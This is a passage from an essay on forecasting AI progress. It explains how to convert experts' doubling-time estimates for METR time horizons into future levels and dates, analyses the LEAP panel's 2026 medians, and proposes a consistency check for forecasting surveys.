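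There is little evidence for any value of q. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. They also suggest that the opposite could be true for AI, which might need large amounts of training on tasks of each new length. METR's argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite has a weakness. METR scores models on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, so a model better than any person could still fail more often as tasks get longer and have a finite horizon.

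In December 2025 Kokotajlo doubted that the recent acceleration showed each doubling was taking less time than the last. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, and he thought the more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which they couldn't keep doing at that pace. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that assuming steady exponential growth delayed his model's date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also assuming a four-month doubling time brought the date forward to 2030.

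By August 2026 the group wanted a measure that depended less on this assumption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate the doubling time of uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The doubling time applies to the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, and starting from there would take 44 months. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and starting from there would take 13 months. The staff probably exaggerate, but if they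 always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, their reports still give the right doubling time.

The group also uses revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon, so they enter fivefold to sevenfold a year as the current rate. As in Chloe's forecast, they have a reason for damping the trend, and asking them for the rate makes the damping obvious.

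### Economic growth under AI scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked participants to forecast annual growth in American gross domestic product (GDP) for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

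The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. Under slow progress, it can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses all freelance software engineers and shortens years of research to months or days.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median overall forecast was 2.5% growth a year in every group, compared with a typical long-run forecast of 1.7% from government agencies and private forecasters. Economists expected 3.5% by 2050 under rapid progress, a scenario they gave a 14% chance.

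Asking for the size of the economy could have obscured this difference. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year for 24 years ends up 128% larger, but an expert who adds up the 3.5% increases without compounding would answer 84%. That is close to the 81% that an expert who expects 2.5% growth would get by compounding correctly.

The scenarios also help separate beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its consequences. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts lies between scenarios. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how fast AI will improve. Economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, demographic pressures and possible infrastructure bottlenecks.

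That conclusion is too strong for 2050. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, but not how it develops over the next 20 years. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress to 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects. The survey also doesn't provide a rate of AI progress, because participants chose between descriptions of AI's abilities at a single date.

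### Checking the rates against outcomes

No survey appears to have shown that experts forecast AI more accurately when they give rates than when they give levels or dates. Most of the rates can't be scored yet, and some never will be, because nobody can measure what fraction of the distance to human ability a field has covered. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the dates that the 2016 respondents gave for specific achievements, and found six too early and six too late.

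METR's pilot question can't resolve as "no" before 2029. Even then, a panel would have to judge when models built with different algorithms performed equally well. Karger and colleagues' earliest forecasts are for 2030.

The AI Futures Project's doubling times are easier to check. METR later estimated doubling times of about 4.3 and 2.9 months for recent models. Both are within Lifland and Jurkovic's range, and the first is very close to their median of 4.5 months. But many of those models already existed when Lifland and Jurkovic made their estimate, so the comparison only partly tests their foresight. It also doesn't test the effect of the question's wording, because nobody asked a comparable group of forecasters for a future horizon instead of a doubling time.

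An accurate estimate of the rate doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the date either. In May 2025 Lifland moved his time-horizon model's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 without changing the 4.5-month doubling time. Most of the delay came from accounting better for diminishing returns to software research, and five months came from revising when doublings would start to get shorter.

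## Checking that an expert's rates and levels agree

Researchers can survey the same expert for both a rate and a level, and check whether the two answers agree years before anyone can score either against the outcome. With one line of arithmetic, they can identify someone like Ana, who knows the right doubling time but doesn't compound it.

### The calculation

implied doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(later level / earlier level)

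Under steady growth from a known starting level, the doubling time, the level on a given date and the date a given level is reached each determine the other two. An expert must therefore estimate at least two of them before the estimates can be checked for consistency.

Suppose the time horizon is 2 hours, and an expert says that it doubles every 6 months and will be 10 hours in two years. Four doublings in two years would bring it to 32 hours. Going from 2 hours to 10 takes only 2.3 doublings, or one every 10.3 months. Adding 2 hours every 6 months gives exactly 10 hours, so a likely explanation is that the expert added a fixed amount instead of doubling, though the expert may instead expect the pace to slow.

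If the expert expects the rate to change, add up the doublings in each period:

later level = earlier level × 2^(doublings in period 1 + doublings in period 2 + …)

An expert who expects a doubling every 6 months this year and every 24 months next year expects 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 doublings, which raises a level of 2 hours to about 11 hours. That is one doubling every 9.6 months over the two years. Averaging 6 and 24 months wrongly gives a doubling time of 15 months, which implies only 1.6 doublings and a level of about 6 hours. The expert's answer of 11 hours is consistent with the two yearly rates, although it looks far too low if the only stated doubling time is 6 months. Researchers therefore need to ask for a rate for each year to distinguish an arithmetic error from an expected slowdown.

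An expert who expects the pace to rise, as METR found it had at Anthropic, can enter more doublings for the later years.

Both levels must measure the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in December 2025. The best 80% horizon on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours. These figures imply a doubling time of about 70 days, but between the two dates METR switched to a larger set of tasks and corrected an error in its calculations. The switch alone can change a rate considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. Over two years, those rates give 104-fold and 295-fold growth.

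Mixing up success rates causes an even larger error. In April 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% horizon. An expert who used the 12-hour figure to answer a question about the 80% horizon would start three doublings too high.

### What the expert panel expected

In the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists answered two questions about METR's 80% horizon. They forecast the longest horizon by the end of 2026, and when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more.

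The Forecasting Research Institute gives a baseline of 1.5 hours for 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. The institute published these medians but no growth rates, so we calculated the rest of the table. We give the longer doubling times as ranges because "2030" could mean any date in that year.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
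|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time until then | 7.1 months | 6.9 months | 8.4 months |
| Median year for reaching 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 29–39 months | 10–20 months | 85–93 months |
| 8 hours if the doubling time stays constant | September 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
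| 8 hours if the yearly increase stays constant | September 2028 | July 2028 | April 2029 |

The three groups nearly agree about 2026. The experts' doubling time of 7.1 months (216 days) is also close to the 204 days that Kwa and colleagues found for the 80% horizon in METR's original data. The UK AI Security Institute's more recent estimate is much shorter, at 4.2 months, which would bring the horizon to 6 hours by the end of 2026.

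Forecast growth slows sharply after 2026. The superforecasters forecast that the horizon will reach 8 hours in 2028, and a straight line would reach that level in July 2028. Their answer is consistent with linearizing, but it is equally consistent with slower exponential growth, since a horizon that doubled every 10 to 20 months would also reach 8 hours during 2028.

Linear extrapolation alone can't explain the experts' answers. Someone who kept adding hours at the 2026 pace would reach 8 hours in September 2028 and about 14 hours by the end of 2030. The experts' date for reaching 8 hours is at least 15 months later, so they must also have expected a slowdown, doubted the measurement or understood the questions differently.

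The experts' two medians together imply an extreme slowdown. Each doubling would have to take more than three times as long as the one before, compared with 10% longer in Lifland and Jurkovic's pessimistic case. If the first doubling took 6 months, the second would take about 20 months and the third more than five years.

### Reasons for the gap other than faulty compounding

The medians may belong to different people. In this invented example, none of three experts extrapolates in a straight line:

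| | Expectation | End of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Doubling every 11.4 months | 2.5 hours | August 2028 |
| Expert B | Doubling every 7.1 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Expert C | Fast growth, then a long stall | 5 hours | 2031 |
| Median | | 3.4 hours | August 2028 |

A and B both expect steady doubling and C expects a stall, but the medians fall almost exactly on a straight line, which would reach 8 hours in September 2028. B supplies the median level and A the median date. Such mixtures are a serious possibility because the experts disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and individual experts' uncertainty for the other half.

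To settle this, the institute could compare each person's forecasts for the two horizons with their written rationale. That would show how many expected a slowdown and how many gave no reason for one. The institute can link a person's answers, since it compared what 264 experts and superforecasters said about AI's impact on society in the first and eighth waves, and it also analyses the panel's rationales.

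News during the survey also complicates the comparison. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Anyone who saw that figure and then forecast 3.4 hours for 2026 expected hardly any further growth that year. Growth that slow, starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May, implies a doubling time of almost five years. If the same person forecast 8 hours for 2030, they would be expecting growth to speed up after 2026, the opposite of the pattern in the table. Without knowing when people answered, nobody can say how much this affected the medians.

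The starting level is also somewhat uncertain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is above all three groups' medians for the end of the year. Rounding or a later re-estimate by METR might explain the difference from 3.1 hours.

Rounding also matters when the interval is short. An expert who rounded 3.4 hours down to 3 would have an implied doubling time of 8.4 months, and one who rounded it up to 4 would have one of 5.9 months. A difference that small isn't worth asking an expert about, but the gap between 7 months and 29 is far too large for rounding to explain.

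The wording of the date question could also have led experts to give later dates. Taken literally, "8 hours or more" includes tasks that take months. A model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would succeed less than 80% of the time on those tasks, so an expert who read the question literally would be right to give a later date.

Other experts may have expected progress to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a specific reason to expect this. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. But a return to the old trend would be too mild a slowdown to explain the experts' date of 2030. Tenfold yearly growth would raise the horizon from 1.5 hours to 7.5 by the end of 2026, and the horizon would reach 8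 hours within a month even if growth then slowed to threefold. Threefold growth from the experts' own 3.4 hours would reach 8 hours in October 2027.

In May, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and verification, and that nobody knows whether the curves will continue at higher success rates. An expert who shares this view could expect a quick gain from the tools followed by a long wait, as in the medians. Marcus doesn't give a date or a rate, though, so his argument can explain the direction of the slowdown but not its size.

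The 80% horizon had only recently passed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where task difficulty is flat. That could also justify forecasting a slower pace from April 2026 onwards, but not a sudden drop to a quarter of that pace at the end of the year. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range, and 1.5, 3.4 and 8 hours all lie above it.

Finally, some experts may have expected METR to stop measuring while models were still improving. METR says it may skip some releases, and in May it had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Someone raised a similar worry on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Around the time the survey opened, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance of an 80% horizon of at least 3 hours during 2026. One commenter still preferred to bet that the question would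 end without an answer, because the set of tasks might not last. An expert with the same doubt could give a late date for METR's figure while expecting the models to improve quickly.

### Turning ranges of rates into ranges of levels

Experts should give ranges as well as single figures, and ranges convert in the same way. If an expert puts a 90% chance on fewer than 3 doublings in a year, that implies a 90% chance of less than 8-fold growth that year. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the number of doublings convert to the same percentiles of the level.

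The order reverses for doubling times, because a longer doubling time means a lower level. Prices from early February on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* show this reversal. GPT-5.2 held the record at the time, at about 6 hours, and the 12 months in the table start from its release.

| Record at the end of 2026 | Chance of exceeding it | Doublings from 6 hours | Implied doubling time |
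|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 86% | 1.0 | 12 months |
| 20 hours | 53% | 1.7 | 6.9 months |
| 40 hours | 14% | 2.7 | 4.4 months |

The traders' 14th percentile for the level (12 hours) corresponds to the 86th percentile for the doubling time (12 months). A survey that matched low doubling times with low levels would reverse the two ends of the range.

The median growth factor converts directly to the median number of doublings, but the same isn't true of averages. For example, if the yearly growth factor is equally likely to be 2 or 8, its average is 5, but the average number of doublings is 2, which corresponds to a factor of 4. Researchers who want to convert survey results later should therefore ask for percentiles rather than an "expected" value.

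Probabilities make it possible to compare an expert's date forecasts with their level forecasts. A record can't fall unless METR revises its estimates, so a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by the end of 2030 is the same forecast as a median record of 8 hours at that date. If an expert gives both figures and they differ, an expected slowdown can't explain the difference. This check is stricter than comparing rates, but it works only when the level and date questions share a deadline or a threshold. The panel already collects some of the data needed, since the Forecasting Research Institute has reported the years by which forecasters saw a 5% and a 50% chance of an event.

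The conversion is best left to a computer, because people handle uncertain growth even worse than steady growth. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) described an asset worth 10,000 that was equally likely to gain 70% or lose 60% in each of twelve periods. Participants won €20 if they bet on the range that contained its final value. The most popular range, with 43% of bets, was 12,800 to 19,200. Only 6% chose the range up to 6,400, where the asset ends up 80% of the time.

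A gain of 70% followed by a loss of 60% leaves 68% of the money, so six of each turn 10,000 into 989. Someone who adds the percentages instead gets an average gain of 5% per period, or 16,000 after twelve periods, which is in the middle of the popular range. In further experiments, Ensthaler and colleagues found that people generally also underestimated the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

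For AI, the same error would make an expert's range for a future level far too narrow. Suppose a horizon is equally likely to grow 2-fold or 8-fold in each of the next three years. Total growth will be between 8-fold and 512-fold. Someone who adds 100% or 700% of the starting level each year will expect between 4-fold and 22-fold. This person is right about how uncertain the yearly pace is, but the top of their range for the level is only 5.5 times the bottom, when it should be 64 times.

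A range for each year isn't enough to calculate a range for the whole period. Suppose an expert's 80% range is 1 to 3 doublings in each of four years. If each year's pace is independent of the others, fast and slow years partly cancel out, and the 80% range for the total is about 6 to 10 doublings, or 64-fold to 1,024-fold growth. If the expert instead expects one pace to last all four years but is unsure what it will be, the range is 4 to 12 doublings, or 16-fold to 4,096-fold growth. Asking for the total doublings over the whole period avoids having to guess which the expert meant.

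### Combining experts' rates

When experts disagree, the unit affects their average. Suppose one expert expects a doubling time of 4 months and another expects 12.

| What the organisers average | Average | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times (4 and 12 months) | 8 months | 2.8 |
| Doublings per year (3 and 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Yearly growth factors (8 and 2) | 5 | 5 |

The experts' answers give no reason to prefer one row over another. Averaging doubling times gives more weight to the slow expert, while averaging growth factors gives more weight to the fast one. Averaging doublings per year is a sensible default for a quantity that people plot on a logarithmic scale. But someone planning for the average amount of computing power needed has good reason to average the levels instead.

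Averaging levels also gives the faster forecast more influence over the implied growth rate as the forecast gets longer. After one year the two experts expect 8-fold and 2-fold growth, and the average is 5-fold. After five years they expect 32,768-fold and 32-fold, and the average is 16,400-fold. That average implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the fast expert's 4 months, so it barely reflects the slow expert's view. A reader who saw only the averages might think the group expected growth to accelerate, although neither expert does.

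The median avoids most of these problems. With an odd number of experts, the middle expert is the same person whichever unit the organisers use. With an even number, the organisers average the two middle answers, which are usually close together. But the median ignores how far away the extremes are, and the faster extreme may matter most to a government preparing for rapid progress.

Averaging the experts' probabilities also avoids choosing a unit. Each expert can state the chance that the horizon will pass 8, 40 or 167 hours by a given date, and those chances are the same whether the expert was thinking in doubling times or in levels. If both experts in the example are certain of their rates, the combined forecast is an even chance of 2-fold or 8-fold growth. That describes their disagreement better than a forecast of 4-fold growth, which neither expects.

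Whichever method they use, the organisers should check that each person's answers are consistent before combining them. The three invented experts show that medians can appear to conflict even when each individual is consistent. Opposite errors by different people can also cancel, leaving a group forecast that looks sound.

### A procedure for surveys

The check could fit into an online survey like this:

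1. State the latest measured level, its date, the set of tasks and the success rate.
2. Ask for a future level and for the number of doublings expected in each year, in random order and on separate screens. Ask for a range with each.
3. Calculate the level that the rates imply, and the doubling time that the level implies.
4. Show the expert both results. If they differ by more than rounding could explain, ask why.
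5. Let the expert change the rates, the level, both or neither.
6. Keep the original answers, the revised answers and the reason.

The random order lets the organisers compare the two wordings fairly by using only each person's first answer, which the other question couldn't have influenced. It also lets them see whether asking for the rate first makes people's levels more consistent with it.

An expert who gave the panel's medians would learn that 3.4 hours implies doubling every 7 months in 2026, and that 8 hours in 2030 implies doubling every 29 to 39 months after 2026. Someone like Ana would probably correct the date, while someone like Chloe could keep both answers and explain what she expects to slow progress after 2026. An expert who doubts that METR will still be publishing time horizons could say so, and the organisers would then know not to treat the date as a forecast of AI ability.

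Several existing methods give experts similar feedback. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a well-known protocol for expert judgment, a facilitator fits a probability distribution to an expert's answers and reads back values that the expert didn't state, so that the expert can correct them. The Delphi method, which Sarma and colleagues describe as structured consensus through repeated, anonymous feedback, instead shows experts the group's answers. It is better to check that an expert's own answers agree before showing them anyone else's views, because the experts in the 2022 tournament lowered their spending forecasts after discussion and became less accurate.

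*Future progress in artificial intelligence (2025)* reports a survey that used a simple version of this check. Experts gave probabilities for several possible effects of AI on humanity, and the form displayed the running total in green if it was 100% and in red if it wasn't. This showed experts when they had made an arithmetic mistake without suggesting which probability to change.

A survey about growth shouldn't copy the red warning, though. Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, but a growth rate can change. A warning would mark Chloe's reasoned forecast as an error, and she might change it just to get rid of the colour. The survey could instead state the implied rate and ask an open question, so that a slowdown is treated as a legitimate answer.

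Forecasting questions can also include the conversion between rates and levels. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave the doubling times implied by different records, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. A record of 6 hours corresponded to doubling every 9 months, 8 hours to every 7 months and 12 hours to every 5.3 months. This spares traders the arithmetic, but the organisers can't find out who would have got it wrong.

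### Does the feedback steer experts?

People dislike appearing inconsistent, so an expert may revise a carefully considered level to match a rate that was only a guess. Another may invent a reason for a slowdown after seeing the gap. Both answers would pass the check on the second attempt but be no better than before, and possibly worse.

Organisers could test the feedback by showing it to a random half of the experts and giving the other half the same chance to revise without it. If the feedback helps, the first half's revisions should improve more on the accuracy of their original answers, which is why those answers matter. Asking experts to explain a mismatch between their rates and levels before offering the chance to revise would also make it harder for them to drop an expected slowdown merely because revising is easier than explaining.

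If most experts keep their rates and revise their levels, they probably compounded the rates poorly at first. If they keep their levels and revise their rates, they may have had a clear picture of future AI systems but little idea of the doubling time. A survey that asked only for rates would then have covered only what they knew less well.

The feedback should contain only the expert's own figures. Adding METR's trend at this stage would give the expert a new anchor, and nobody could tell whether the anchor or the consistency check had changed the expert's mind. Organisers who want to show METR's measurements can do so in a later step.

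### Consistent answers can still be wrong

The check tests whether an expert's answers are consistent with each other, and they can be consistent at any rate. Ben passes because his level matches his 19-month doubling time. Cotra's January 2026 forecast would also have passed, but she abandoned it within weeks.

In studies of probability judgment, people who gave consistent answers to logically related questions have tended to be somewhat more accurate, possibly because careful people are both more consistent and better informed. Giving those people more weight has sometimes improved a group's forecast. But those studies concern probabilities, which have to obey fixed rules. An expert's rate and level can disagree because the expert expects the rate to change, so giving experts less weight for a mismatch would penalise those who expect change.

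Tools would further weaken the connection between consistency and skill. If the survey calculates levels from rates, every expert's rates and levels will agree, regardless of skill. Only the original answers, given without help, could identify the more careful experts.

Organisers should apply the check only to answers about the same thing. The panel's median expert expects AI to do 8-hour tasks by 2030 but artificial general intelligence only by 2050, and those dates don't conflict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still give a late date for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

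Once METR's figures for the end of 2026 are final, LEAP could test whether consistency predicts accuracy by comparing people whose two horizon forecasts fitted their written reasons with people whose forecasts didn't. It shouldn't simply reward those who expected constant doubling, because fast progress would make them look more accurate merely for being optimistic.
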